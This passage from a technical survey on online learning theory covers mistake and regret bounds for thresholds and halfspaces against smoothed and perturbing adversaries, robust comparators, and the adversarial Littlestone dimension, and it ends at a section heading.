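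Levels are easy to calculate for thresholds on [0,1] when chance adds uniform noise of width γ to a centre in [0,1]. The thresholds that fit all examples so far form an interval. Let ℓ_k be the shortest such interval that has level k. A point belongs to the critical region for level k if it is at least ℓ_{k−1} from both ends, since either label must leave an interval of at least that length. The noise can give this region probability ε only if the region is at least εγ long. Hence

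ℓ_k = 2ℓ_{k−1} + εγ, with ℓ_0 = 0,

which gives ℓ_k = (2^k − 1)εγ. At the start the interval has length 1, so k(ε) is the largest whole number not exceeding

log₂(1 + 1/(εγ)).

For T = 10,000, γ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 1/T, k(ε) is 33, and the learner makes at most 34 errors on average. Keeping the higher level means keeping the longer part of the interval, so the bound of 35 found earlier for the midpoint rule also holds for this learner.

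The calculation also shows why the two-valued noise of ±γ/2 fails. An interval of any length can receive probability 1/2, so k(ε) is infinite for every ε up to 1/2. For the mixture of uniform points and exact search points, k(ε) is infinite for every ε up to δ.

### Linear classes

For thresholds, the condition P(A) ≤ ρ(Q(A)) only needs to hold when A is an interval. Blanchard and Kpotufe extend this to halfspaces in d dimensions whose boundaries need not pass through the origin. A family of distributions is learnable exactly when some Q and ρ satisfy the inequality for every P in the family and every slab A, the region between two parallel hyperplanes. Projecting the points onto a line perpendicular to a slab turns the slab into an interval, so the problem reduces to thresholds on one-dimensional projections. The same families are learnable against oblivious and adaptive adversaries, although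 the rates may differ.

The horizontal segments in the unit square fail this test. Each segment's projection onto the vertical axis puts all the mass at one height, and the adversary can run a binary search over heights.

A different example passes this test even though every permitted distribution lies on a set of zero area. Suppose the adversary picks a centre in the unit disc, and noise moves the point a fixed distance r in a uniformly random direction, so that it lands on a circle. A thin slab of width w contains the largest fraction of the circle, about 0.45√(w/r), when it touches the edge from inside. This fraction tends to 0 with w, so halfspaces in the plane are learnable. On the line, however, a displacement of fixed length in a random direction takes only two values, and this noise makes thresholds unlearnable.

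The result covers any class of rules that becomes linear after a fixed transformation of the points, such as polynomial classifiers of bounded degree or the last layer of a neural network with fixed earlier layers.

One algorithm learns halfspaces under every learnable family, without knowing which family it faces. On realizable streams it is a nearest-neighbour rule:

1. Find the region where all halfspaces that fit the past examples answer 0, and the region where they all answer 1.
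2. Predict the label of whichever region is closer to the new point.

For thresholds on the line, this is the midpoint rule, which indeed needs to know neither the width of the noise nor its shape.

Blanchard and Kpotufe call such an algorithm optimistic, because it assumes only that learning is possible. They also construct one for every class of VC dimension 1. When the labels are arbitrary, it runs Hedge on experts, each of which updates its rule in at most about √T preset rounds. It is not known whether every class has an optimistic learner. Blanchard and colleagues' algorithms work for all classes of finite VC dimension, but only for families that are generalized smooth, which excludes cases such as the noise on a circle.

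## Comparing the learner with rules that tolerate small shifts

The guarantees for thresholds so far all depend on a limit on the adversary. Montasser and colleagues drop the limit and weaken the comparator instead. The adversary may place x_t anywhere, with unlimited precision, and the learner sees it unshifted. The learner is judged only on its label for x_t, but a rule in H is counted as wrong unless it labels x_t and every small shift of x_t correctly. This makes binary search less effective for the adversary, because its points soon lie so close to every threshold that fits the labels that those thresholds are counted as wrong too.

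### Three kinds of tolerance

Montasser and colleagues define three versions of the comparator. In each, it is the rule that pays least over the whole stream.

- Worst-case shift: this is the robust comparator, which pays 1 unless it is right on the whole ball of radius γ around x_t.
- Gaussian shift: Gaussian noise with standard deviation r moves each coordinate of x_t. A rule pays 1 unless it labels the noisy point correctly with probability above 1/2 + ε/2.
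- Output margin: the labels are −1 and +1, and each rule is the sign of a function f with values between −1 and 1. The function pays 1 unless y_t f(x_t) > γ.

Neither the worst-case count nor the Gaussian count is always stricter. Suppose a rule outputs 1 at a single point a and 0 elsewhere, and x_t is a point very close to a with label 0. This adds to the rule's worst-case count but not to its Gaussian count, because the noise lands on a with probability zero. Now suppose a rule outputs 1 only on [0.49, 0.51], and x_t = 0.5 with label 1. For γ = 0.005, the rule is correct on the whole ball, so its worst-case count does not increase. But noise with r = 0.1 moves the point outside the interval 92% of the time, which adds to the Gaussian count.

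### The rounding algorithm

For worst-case shifts, the learner deliberately discards the adversary's precision:

1. Before the game, it picks a finite set Z with a member within γ of every point in the space. For each point x, it fixes one such member, φ(x).
2. It lists every labelling of Z that some rule in H produces.
3. In each round, it rounds x_t to φ(x_t) and predicts by running Hedge on the rounded points, with the labellings as its rules.

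Let h be any rule, and consider its labelling of Z. If the labelling is wrong in round t, then h gives φ(x_t) the wrong label. Since φ(x_t) is within γ of x_t, h incurs a robust loss in that round. The labelling therefore makes at most as many errors as h has rounds with robust loss, so any bound on Hedge's regret against the best labelling also holds against the robust comparator.

Let M be the number of points in Z and D the VC dimension of H. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma there are at most (eM/D)^D labellings, and Montasser and colleagues obtain

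regret ≤ √(TD ln(eM/D)).

For thresholds on [0,1] with γ = 0.001, the 500 points 0.001, 0.003, …, 0.999 are enough. With T = 10,000, the bound is √(10,000 · ln(500e)), or about 269. Counting labelings directly gives a smaller bound. Thresholds can label these points in only 501 ways, so Hedge's regret is at most √(5,000 · ln 501), or about 176. Reducing γ to 0.000001 raises this bound only to about 256.

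If some threshold never incurs a loss, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining labellings, as it did when the adversary could choose only multiples of 0.001. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) credits this halving algorithm to Barzdin and Littlestone. Nine errors would require at least 512 labellings, so the learner makes at most eight.

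No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer. The adversary runs its binary search as before, but after each round it also gives up the thresholds within γ of the point it showed. To force k errors it needs an interval of length

ℓ_k = 2ℓ_{k−1} + 2γ, with ℓ_0 = 0,

which gives ℓ_k = 2γ(2^k − 1). This is 0.51 for k = 8 and 1.022 for k = 9, so eight errors fit into [0,1] and nine do not.

### Points near the boundary

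A learner can have small regret against this comparator and still make many errors. If the adversary runs its randomized binary search for all 10,000 rounds, the learner makes about 5,000 errors. From round 10 onwards, every threshold that fits the labels lies within 0.001 of the point shown, so it is counted as wrong in each of those rounds. A threshold further away gives all the later points the same label, which is right only about half the time. The comparator is therefore also counted as wrong about 5,000 times, and the regret is small only because no threshold does well.

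The bound is informative when few points lie near the boundary of a good rule. A threshold θ pays at most once for each of its ordinary errors and once for each point within γ of θ. For γ = 0.001, the rounding algorithm therefore guarantees that, for every θ,

learner's errors ≤ (errors of h_θ) + (points within 0.001 of θ) + 176.

If h_θ makes no errors and 50 points lie that close to θ, the learner makes at most 226 errors. Hedge also has a sharper bound for cases where the comparator pays little. If the comparator pays L* in total and there are N labellings, a suitable learning rate gives

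regret ≤ √(2L* ln N) + ln N.

For L* = 50 and N = 501 this is about 31, so the learner makes at most 81 errors.

A smaller γ puts fewer points near the boundary but requires a larger cover. The learner does not have to choose γ in advance. Montasser and colleagues note that it can run copies of the algorithm for many values of γ and combine them with Hedge. The combination does nearly as well as the best single γ, with extra regret that depends only on ln ln(1/γ).

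### A matching lower bound

For some classes, the dependence on the size of the cover is unavoidable. If N points in any metric space are more than 2γ apart, the balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. An example is then the class from the lower bound for smooth adversaries, with these balls in place of the cells. Each rule in it has one threshold in each of D blocks and is constant on every ball.

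If the adversary shows only the centres, a rule that is right at a centre is right on the whole ball, so tolerance costs the comparator nothing. The same binary searches as before then force regret of order

√(TD ln(N/D)).

In the unit ball of d-dimensional space, ln N is of order d ln(1/γ). A bound that holds for every class must therefore grow with the dimension d as well as with D.

For a particular class, the rounding bound can be far from optimal. The optimal bound comes from partial rules. For each rule h, the partial rule h_γ agrees with h wherever h is constant on the ball of radius γ around the point, and is undefined elsewhere. Littlestone's theory also applies to partial rules, and his Standard Optimal Algorithm is again optimal on realizable streams. The halving argument shows that the Littlestone dimension of the partial rules is at most D log₂(eM/D), even if the original class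 has infinite Littlestone dimension. For thresholds with γ = 0.001, the dimension of the partial rules is exactly 8.

### Gaussian shifts and output margins

A similar algorithm handles Gaussian shifts. When x moves, the probability that h labels the noisy point correctly changes by at most about 0.8/r times the distance moved. The learner can therefore round x_t by up to about 0.31εr while lowering this probability by at most ε/4.

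For each point of the cover, the learner also fixes in advance a set of order D/ε² noisy copies. VC theory guarantees that the set can be chosen so that every rule's share of correct labels on it is within ε/4 of the true probability. The learner runs Hedge on the labellings that the rules produce on all the copies, and each labelling predicts the majority label among the copies of the rounded point. If h incurs no loss in round t, it is right with probability above 1/2 + ε/2 at x_t and above 1/2 + ε/4 at the rounded point. It is therefore right on more than half of the rounded point's copies, so its labelling predicts correctly. With M points in the cover, the regret is of order √(TD ln(M/ε²)).

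The method fails for ε = 0 because the comparator would be the ordinary one. The noisy point is more likely to land on the same side of a threshold as x_t than on the other, however close x_t is to the threshold.

When the margin is measured on the output, the rounding bound also requires the functions to change gradually. Suppose f changes by at most L times the distance between any two points. Rounding x_t by at most γ/(2L) then changes f by at most γ/2, so a prediction with margin above γ keeps its sign, and the bound applies with a cover at this finer scale. Without a limit on L, the functions could be thresholds with outputs −1 and +1. Every correct answer would then have margin 1, and the adversary could still force mistakes by the usual binary search.

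### Halfspaces and the Perceptron

For halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the origin, the three comparators coincide if the parameters match. Let w be a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and write ⟨w, x⟩ for the inner product. With labels −1 and +1, y⟨w, x⟩ is the distance from x to the boundary if the halfspace is right at x, and minus that distance if it is wrong. The halfspace is right on the whole ball exactly when y⟨w, x⟩ > γ, which is also the condition for an output margin above γ. Under Gaussian noise it is right with probability Φ(y⟨w, x⟩/r), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Gaussian count is therefore the same as the other two when

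γ = r Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/2).

For example, r = 0.1 and ε = 0.1 correspond to a ball of radius about 0.0126.

The oldest guarantee for halfspaces with a margin is for the Perceptron, which starts with w = 0, predicts the sign of ⟨w, x_t⟩, and adds y_t x_t to w after each error. *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013) gives a short proof of Novikoff's 1962 bound on the number of errors. The bound assumes that the points have length at most 1 and that some unit vector v satisfies y_t⟨v, x_t⟩ ≥ γ in every round.

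- Each error raises ⟨v, w⟩ by at least γ, so after k errors it is at least kγ.
- Each error raises the squared length of w by at most 1, because y_t⟨w, x_t⟩ is not positive when the Perceptron errs. After k errors the length is at most √k.

Since ⟨v, w⟩ cannot exceed the length of w, we have kγ ≤ √k, so the Perceptron makes at most 1/γ² errors, regardless of the number of dimensions. *Borsuk-Ulam and Replicable Learning of Large-Margin Halfspaces* (2025) uses this argument to bound the Littlestone dimension of halfspaces with a margin, which it treats as partial rules.

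For arbitrary labels, the comparator is usually measured by its hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩/γ), which is zero when the margin is at least γ and at least 1 when the comparator makes an error. Mohri and Rostamizadeh's bounds imply that the Perceptron's regret against this comparator is at most √T/γ. For T = 10,000 and γ = 0.001, the bound is 100,000, which is vacuous because it is ten times the number of rounds. Thresholds on [0,1] fit this setting if every point gets an extra coordinate equal to 1, which changes the bound by at most a constant factor. The hinge loss also makes the comparator weaker, since a single mislabelled point can add 1,001 to its loss, compared with 1 under the margin count.

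Montasser and colleagues obtain a logarithmic dependence on 1/γ by covering the weight vectors instead of the points. If w′ is within γ of w and x has length at most 1, then ⟨w′, x⟩ and ⟨w, x⟩ differ by at most γ. So w′ is right whenever w is right with a margin above γ. In d dimensions a cover needs at most (1 + 2/γ)^d vectors, and Hedge gives

regret ≤ √(Td ln(1 + 2/γ)).

Rounding the points would give a bound with d² in place of d, because the VC dimension and the logarithm of the cover size both grow with d. If some halfspace has a margin above γ on the whole stream, the halving algorithm on the same cover makes at most d log₂(1 + 2/γ) errors. Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby found a bound of this order in 2004. The table compares the bounds for d = 10 and T = 10,000.

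| Guarantee | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors with a margin, Perceptron: 1/γ² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Errors with a margin, halving: d log₂(1 + 2/γ) | 43 | 76 | 109 |
| Regret against hinge loss, Perceptron: √T/γ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Regret, covering the points: √(Td² ln(1 + 2/γ)) | 1,745 | 2,303 | 2,757 |
| Regret, covering the weights: √(Td ln(1 + 2/γ)) | 552 | 728 | 872 |

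The Perceptron does better in high dimensions if the margin is wide. For γ = 0.1, its mistake bound is smaller in 23 or more dimensions. But this assumes points of length at most 1, and Montasser and colleagues point out that lengths typically grow like √d. The Perceptron's bound then becomes d/γ², while the other bound grows only by a logarithmic factor.

Littlestone's Winnow algorithm, which multiplies weights instead of adding to them, suits rules that use few coordinates. Suppose points have 1,000 coordinates, each −1 or +1, and the label is the majority value of five of them. The mistake bound is 5,000 for the Perceptron and about 7,150 for halving on the cover. Winnow's bound is 25 ln 1,000, or about 170, up to a constant factor.

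### Adding noise to make the stream smooth

The learner can also perturb the points at random, for example by replacing x_t with a random member of Z within γ of it, and then use an algorithm for smooth adversaries. This replacement makes the stream 1/M-smooth with respect to the uniform distribution on Z, even though the adversary chose the original points without restriction. The regret bound is of the same order as for rounding, but the comparator's loss in each round is only the share of nearby members of Z that it mislabels. This is never more than its robust loss, so the guarantee is slightly stronger.

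If the learner adds Gaussian noise instead, the comparator's loss in each round is its probability of error on the noisy point. The total error probability can be far larger than the Gaussian count defined earlier. Suppose the points alternate between r/4 to the left and r/4 to the right of a threshold, with correct labels. Noise carries each point across the threshold about 40% of the time, so the total error probability over 10,000 rounds is about 4,000, while the Gaussian count with ε = 0.1 is zero. Conversely, the Gaussian count is never more than twice the total error probability plus εT.

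Conversely, the rounding algorithm also works when random noise has already shifted the adversary's points. With uniform noise of width w and γ = w/(2T), few points land near the boundary, and the cover has about T/w points, as many as the grid in the direct proof for noisy thresholds.

### Classifiers that must withstand shifts themselves

The halving algorithm can also train a classifier that has to be right on every shift of up to γ. Here the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the comparator must tolerate slightly larger shifts, of up to (1 + α)γ. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced this relaxation. Suppose some rule in H is always right under the larger shifts. Montasser and colleagues train the classifier as follows:

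1. Build the halving algorithm on a cover of radius αγ.
2. Go through the examples in order. Whenever a shift of up to γ fools the current classifier, feed that shifted point to the algorithm as an error.
3. Repeat until the classifier gets through the whole sample without being fooled.

The good rule is right on the ball of radius αγ around every shifted point, because that ball lies inside the larger one around the original. The mistake bound k of the halving algorithm therefore applies, and at most k examples determine the final classifier. A classifier that depends on so few examples and fits all m of them also does well on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its robust error rate is at most

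(2/(m − 2k)) · (k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

For thresholds with γ = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the cover has radius 0.001 and k is 8. With 2,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 1.6%.

### The cost of computation

For thresholds, Hedge needs only 501 weights. For halfspaces with d = 10 and γ = 0.01, the bound on the size of the cover is about 10²³. If some halfspace has the required margin throughout, cutting-plane methods do not need the cover, much as the ellipsoid method does not need one for smooth adversaries.

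With arbitrary labels, an efficient method exists if the comparator is scored by its hinge loss. Qian, Rakhlin and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors*, average the predictions of random weight vectors, drawn with a probability density that falls exponentially with their past hinge loss. The hinge loss is convex in w, so the density is log-concave, a single-peaked shape from which known algorithms can sample efficiently. The regret grows only logarithmically with 1/γ. On a stream with margin 0.01, d = 10, T = 10,000 and vectors of length at most 1, their bound is about 302 errors, compared with 10,000 for the Perceptron and 76 for halving.

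The margin count is harder to compute with, because it jumps from 0 to 1. Even when the data are independent draws from one distribution, Montasser and colleagues report that the best known algorithms for halfspaces take time exponential in 1/γ. Some researchers therefore accept an error rate that is a multiple of the comparator's, as Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2019) do in *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin*. According to *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods* (2012), the best factor known for an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/γ was of order

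(1/γ)/√(ln(1/γ)).

For γ = 0.01, this factor is about 47, ignoring constants. If the comparator incurs a loss in 1% of cases, the bound therefore guarantees only that the learner errs in at most about 47% of cases, barely better than guessing. The same paper proves that no efficient algorithm that fits linear functions by convex optimization can improve the factor by more than a power of ln(1/γ). Montasser and colleagues take the difficulty with independent data as a sign that efficient online algorithms for the margin count may not exist, but leave the question open.

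## Shifted inputs whose originals are revealed afterwards

In the last section the adversary never moved a point, and only the comparator had to tolerate shifts. Ashkezari studies an adversary that does move the points. Each round has three steps:

1. The adversary shows the learner a point z_t.
2. The learner predicts a label.
3. The adversary reveals an original x_t and its label y_t. It may pick any x_t with z_t in U(x_t), and it may do so after seeing the prediction.

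The learner's loss in round t is 1 if it mislabels z_t. It is compared with the rules in H under the robust loss, which is 1 unless the rule labels every point of U(x_t) correctly. A stream is realizable if some rule in H has zero robust loss in every round. The learner knows H and U, and U may assign any set to each point.

A deterministic learner's answer to every possible shifted input z is fixed before the round starts, so the adversary can search all originals for one with a shift that the learner would get wrong. The best mistake bound therefore stays the same if the learner must publish a classifier in each round and a round counts as one mistake unless the classifier is right on all of U(x_t).

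### Trees of paired originals

A shown point can have many possible originals, and the learner risks a mistake when two of them could have opposite labels. Ashkezari adapts Littlestone's tree to this case. Each internal node of an adversarial Littlestone tree holds a pair of originals, x⁰ and x¹, with at least one shift in common. Taking the branch labelled 0 means revealing x⁰ with label 0, and taking the branch labelled 1 means revealing x¹ with label 1. The class H shatters the tree if, for every path from the root, some rule in H correctly labels all shifts of all the originals revealed along the path. The adversarial Littlestone dimension L_U(H) is the depth of the deepest complete tree that H shatters. If U(x) = {x}, the two originals in a pair must be the same point, and L_U(H) is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

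The adversary can force L_U(H) errors on any deterministic learner. At each node, it shows an input that both of the node's originals can be shifted to, then reveals the original whose label differs from the learner's prediction. If it instead picks each branch by a fair coin toss, even a randomized learner makes L_U(H)/2 errors on average.

For example, divide [0,1] into 1,000 cells of length 0.001, and let U(x) be the whole cell that contains x. Two originals share a shift only if they lie in the same cell, and a threshold inside a cell is always wrong on part of that cell. The adversary can therefore only choose among 1,000 cells, and the dimension of thresholds is 9.

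### The orientation game

Ashkezari first solves an easier problem, the orientation game. The adversary names two candidate originals, x⁰ and x¹, that have a common shift. The learner predicts 0 or 1, and the adversary then announces a label y and reveals that x^y was the original.

The optimal algorithm adapts Littlestone's. It keeps the set V of rules that are correct on all shifts of every original revealed so far. Given a pair (x⁰, x¹), let V⁰ be the rules in V that output 0 on all of U(x⁰), and V¹ those that output 1 on all of U(x¹). The algorithm predicts the label whose set has the larger adversarial dimension. Littlestone's argument still applies, with the pair as the root that joins two shattered trees. Each error lowers the adversarial dimension of V by at least one, so the algorithm makes at most L_U(H) errors.

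### From two candidates to many

In the original game, the learner sees only z. It lists the candidate originals for each label. P_0 contains every original that has z among its shifts and for which some rule in V labels all its shifts 0, and P_1 is the same for label 1. For every x⁰ in P_0 and x¹ in P_1, the learner then checks which of the two the orientation algorithm would choose. If some candidate is chosen over every candidate of the opposite label, the learner predicts that candidate's label. This cannot happen for both labels at once, since two such candidates would each have to be chosen over the other. If there is no such candidate, the learner predicts 1.

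Suppose the learner errs, and the adversary reveals x_t with label y_t. This x_t was on the list, and it must have lost a comparison, because otherwise the learner would have predicted y_t. The learner gives the orientation algorithm the pair from that comparison, together with the correct label. The orientation algorithm had chosen wrongly on that pair, so every round it receives is one of its own errors. It makes at most L_U(H) errors, so the learner does too. Together with the adversary's strategy on the tree, this proves that L_U(H) is exactly the best mistake bound for deterministic learners. Ashkezari credits the tournament to *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022), which used it for originals drawn independently from one distribution.

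With the orientation algorithm above, the tournament reduces to a single comparison. The learner predicts the label of the candidate that would leave the set of rules with the largest dimension. For example, with the eight thresholds θ = 1, …, 8 on the integers from 0 to 9 and shifts of at most 1, the learner makes at most three errors, because m consecutive thresholds have dimension log₂ m, rounded down. If the adversary starts with z = 3, the possible originals are 2, 3 and 4.

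| Original | Thresholds left if its label is 0 | Dimension | Thresholds left if its label is 1 | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 to 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 to 8 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 to 8 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 |

Label 0 has the largest dimension, 2, so the learner predicts 0. If that is wrong, at most three thresholds remain, and the learner can make at most one more error.

Ashkezari extends the result to any number of labels, even infinitely many. In this version, each node of the tree also has two different labels, one for each original, and the learner compares candidates across all pairs of labels. The dimension again equals the best mistake bound.

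### Comparison with the ordinary Littlestone dimension

The adversarial dimension L_U(H) never exceeds the ordinary Littlestone dimension L(H). On a realizable stream, some rule labels all of U(x_t) correctly in every round. The shown point z_t belongs to U(x_t), so the pairs (z_t, y_t) form an ordinary realizable stream. A learner that ignores the originals and runs Littlestone's algorithm on these pairs makes at most L(H) errors. Since L_U(H) is the best possible mistake bound, L_U(H) ≤ L(H).

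L_U(H) can be 1 even when the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension of H are both infinite. This happens in an example from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's 2022 paper, where H contains every function and U(x) is the whole space. Only the two constant functions can be right on all shifts, so the first label determines all later ones.

For thresholds on [0,1], however, shifts of up to γ don't reduce the dimension at all. The adversary runs its usual binary search, staying at least γ away from the ends of the interval. To test the midpoint p, it shows p and then does one of two things:

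- It reveals p − γ with label 0. A threshold is right on all shifts of this original only if it answers 0 on [p − 2γ, p], which means θ > p.
- It reveals p + γ with label 1. A threshold is right on all shifts only if it answers 1 on [p, p + 2γ], which means θ ≤ p.

An ordinary adversary imposes the same conditions on θ by labelling p itself. The search can go on forever, so L_U(H) is infinite for every γ below 1/2.

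In the last section, the same comparator limited the learner to eight errors for γ = 0.001, because the adversary had to show points at least γ away from every threshold still in play. Here the adversary must still keep the originals that far away, but it can shift the shown point back to the midpoint. The cells in the earlier example also allow shifts of up to 0.001, but they prevent this. They don't overlap, so the adversary cannot use a shift to single out a location within a cell.

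### The same shifts with independent originals

Thresholds become easy to learn again if the originals are independent draws from one distribution and the adversary controls only the shifts. Suppose the learner has m labelled originals, and some threshold classifies all shifts of up to γ correctly. Let a be the largest original labelled 0 and b the smallest labelled 1. The learner picks any θ with a + γ < θ ≤ b − γ. A new original with label 0 has a misclassified shift only if it is larger than a, and one with label 1 only if it is smaller than b. Among the m + 1 independent draws, at most two can be the largest labelled 0 or the smallest labelled 1, so the expected robust error rate is at most 2/(m + 1), or 1% with 199 examples.

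Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove a bound of this kind for every class of finite VC dimension D and every U. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner reaches a robust error rate of at most ε from a number of examples of order

(D + ln(1/δ))/ε,

provided some rule in H makes no robust errors. Ordinary learning without any shifts already needs this many examples, up to a constant. Earlier bounds could be exponential in D.

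The basic form of their method takes every subset of the sample, finds a rule in H with the fewest robust errors on that subset, and lets these rules vote. If a subset contains an example, its rule is right on all shifts of that example. A rule that errs on shifts of r examples must therefore come from one of the 2^{−r} fraction of subsets that omit all r. A class of VC dimension D can produce only a limited number of error patterns, so patterns with many errors are rare. So if the learner leaves out each of the m examples in turn and the rules trained on the others vote, the vote fails on at most 60D of the m examples. The argument requires the held-out example to be statistically interchangeable with the rest, which an online adversary can prevent.

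### A comparator with more tolerance than the adversary has reach

Against an adversary that chooses the originals, thresholds become learnable if the comparator must tolerate slightly larger shifts than the adversary can make. Suppose the adversary moves points by at most γ, while a rule in H pays 1 unless it is right on the whole ball of radius 2γ around x_t. The learner can then apply the rounding algorithm of Montasser and colleagues to the shown points. Since z_t is within γ of x_t, and its rounded version in the finite set Z is within γ of z_t, the rounded point is within 2γ of x_t. A labelling of Z is therefore wrong only in rounds where its rule pays, and the regret bound is the same as for unshifted points. For thresholds on [0,1] it depends on γ only through ln(1/γ). With γ = 0.001 and T = 10,000 it is again 176, which means that for every θ

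learner's errors ≤ (errors of h_θ on the originals) + (originals within 0.002 of θ) + 176.

The factor of 2 is not essential. If the comparator must tolerate shifts of up to β, for any β > γ, the learner can use a set Z with a member within β − γ of every point. For thresholds, a version of the earlier recursion gives the exact number of errors that the adversary can force on a realizable stream. After showing p, it can reveal p − γ with label 0, which now requires θ > p + (β − γ), or p + γ with label 1, which requires θ ≤ p − (β − γ). Either way it gives up the thresholds within β − γ of p, so forcing k errors takes an interval of length

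2(β − γ)(2^k − 1).

The table gives the largest k that fits into [0,1] when γ = 0.001.

| Comparator's tolerance β | β − γ | Errors the adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.0010001 | 10⁻⁷ | 22 |
| 0.00101 | 10⁻⁵ | 15 |
| 0.002 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 0.011 | 0.01 | 5 |

An adversary with reach γ is therefore exactly as powerful as one that cannot move points but faces a comparator with tolerance β − γ. An extra tolerance of γ/10,000 is enough to reduce the number of errors from infinity to 22.

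### Arbitrary labels

Ashkezari proves that when no rule in H is right on all shifts in every round, the best expected regret is at least of order √(T L_U(H)) and at most of order √(T L_U(H) ln T).

Write L for L_U(H). The upper bound uses a technique from Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence*. The learner runs Hedge on many copies of the algorithm for realizable streams. Each copy has its own list J of at most L rounds and updates its set of rules only in those rounds. One of the copies does nearly as well as the comparator:

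1. Let R be the rounds in which the comparator pays nothing. These rounds form a realizable stream.
2. Run the realizable algorithm on R alone, updating it only after errors. It errs in at most L rounds. Take these as the list J.
3. On the full stream, the copy with this list makes at most L errors in R and at most one in each other round. The comparator pays 1 in each of those other rounds, so the copy makes at most L more errors than the comparator's loss.

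For T ≥ L there are at most (eT/L)^L such lists, and Hedge gives

regret ≤ L + √((T/2) · L ln(eT/L)).

*Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2024) gives a general form of this step, which converts any deterministic learner that updates only after errors.

The lower bound comes from the smooth adversary's coin-tossing strategy on a shattered tree. The adversary shows each node's common shift for T/L rounds and tosses a fair coin each round to choose which of the two originals to reveal. This forces regret of about 0.4√(LT). For the 1,000 cells, with L = 9 and T = 10,000, the lower bound is about 120 and the upper bound about 610. Running Hedge on the labellings of the cells guarantees regret of at most about 186, so the general method is far from optimal here.

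Ashkezari leaves open whether the factor √(ln T) between the bounds is necessary. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that it isn't in ordinary online learning, where the best regret is of order √(L(H)T) for a class H of ordinary dimension L(H). This partly answers the question for shifted points, because the robust comparator incurs a loss whenever it mislabels z_t. An optimal ordinary learner that runs on the shown points therefore also has regret of order √(L(H)T) against the robust comparator, and the gap can remain only for classes whose adversarial dimension is much smaller than L(H).

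### When the learner does not know the allowed shifts

So far the learner has known the map U, but Ashkezari also considers a learner that knows only a finite family G of maps, one of which is U. The learner runs one expert for each map in G. Each expert uses the algorithm for realizable streams as if its map were U, so the expert whose map is U makes at most L_U(H) errors.

If L* is the largest adversarial dimension for any map in G, a version of Hedge makes an expected number of errors of at most

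L* + O(√(L* ln|G|) + ln|G|).

This is useless if a single map in G has infinite dimension. Ashkezari's second bound depends only on the true map. The learner follows the majority of the experts, discards every expert that errs, and starts again with all of them once none are left. Ashkezari states the bound as (L_U(H) + 1) log|G|, but this would be zero when G has only one member. A careful count repairs it. A phase that ends with no experts left costs at most ⌊log₂|G|⌋ + 1 errors, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. There are at most L_U(H) such phases, because the correct expert errs once in each. The last phase, in which the correct expert survives, costs at most ⌊log₂|G|⌋ errors. The total is at most

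(L_U(H) + 1)(⌊log₂|G|⌋ + 1) − 1.

The weighted majority algorithm of Littlestone and Warmuth turns this product into a sum. It halves an expert's weight after each error instead of discarding the expert, and it predicts the label with more weight behind it. Whenever the learner errs, at least half the total weight was wrong, so the total falls by at least a quarter. The correct expert's weight never falls below 2^{−L_U(H)}, and the number of errors is therefore at most

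(L_U(H) + log₂|G|)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.4 (L_U(H) + log₂|G|).

For 1,000 maps, all with dimension 9, discarding experts gives a bound of 99 errors, and halving their weights gives 45. The randomized learner's bound is about 27.

A class from Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's 2022 paper shows that the term log₂|G| is unavoidable. For each n from 1 to N, the class has three points: a_n, which every rule labels 1, b_n, which every rule labels 0, and c_n, which rules may label freely. Under each U, c_n is a possible shift of exactly one of a_n and b_n, and no rule is right on all shifts of c_n. A learner that knows U knows which original c_n comes from, so it makes no errors and L_U(H) = 0. Let G contain all 2^N ways of assigning the points c_n to originals. The adversary shows c_1, …, c_N in turn and reveals whichever original makes the prediction wrong. This forces N = log₂|G| errors, which equals the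 repaired bound.

The learner can run Littlestone's algorithm on the shown points without knowing U and still make at most L(H) errors. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, had already used this argument in a related model. There the originals are independent draws from one distribution, and an attacker who knows the learner's current classifier shifts them. The learner sees the shifted point and then its label, but never the original. The number of successful attacks is at most L(H), whatever U is.

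For thresholds, a learner that knows the full distribution of the originals can still suffer successful attacks. Suppose there are only two originals, one labelled 0 and one labelled 1, and an unknown cut-off θ determines which other points are shifts of the first and which of the second. The learner then has to find θ from the attacks. The 2021 paper proves that for a class of n thresholds, some U allows on the order of log n successful attacks, which matches L(H). For general classes, its lower bound is only of order ln ln L(H), and it leaves open whether extra unshifted examples can help for some of these classes.

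The paper also studies a learner that may call an attack routine during training. Given a classifier and an example, the routine returns a shift that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. With this access, a class is learnable for every unknown U exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite, and that of thresholds on [0,1] is infinite. When the originals are independent draws, a learner that knows U can therefore learn thresholds from a few hundred examples, while one that has only the attack routine cannot learn them for every U. Against Ashkezari's adversary, knowing that U consists of balls of radius γ does not help, because the adversarial dimension of thresholds is also infinite.

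## Originals that are never revealed, and shifts measured in Wasserstein distance

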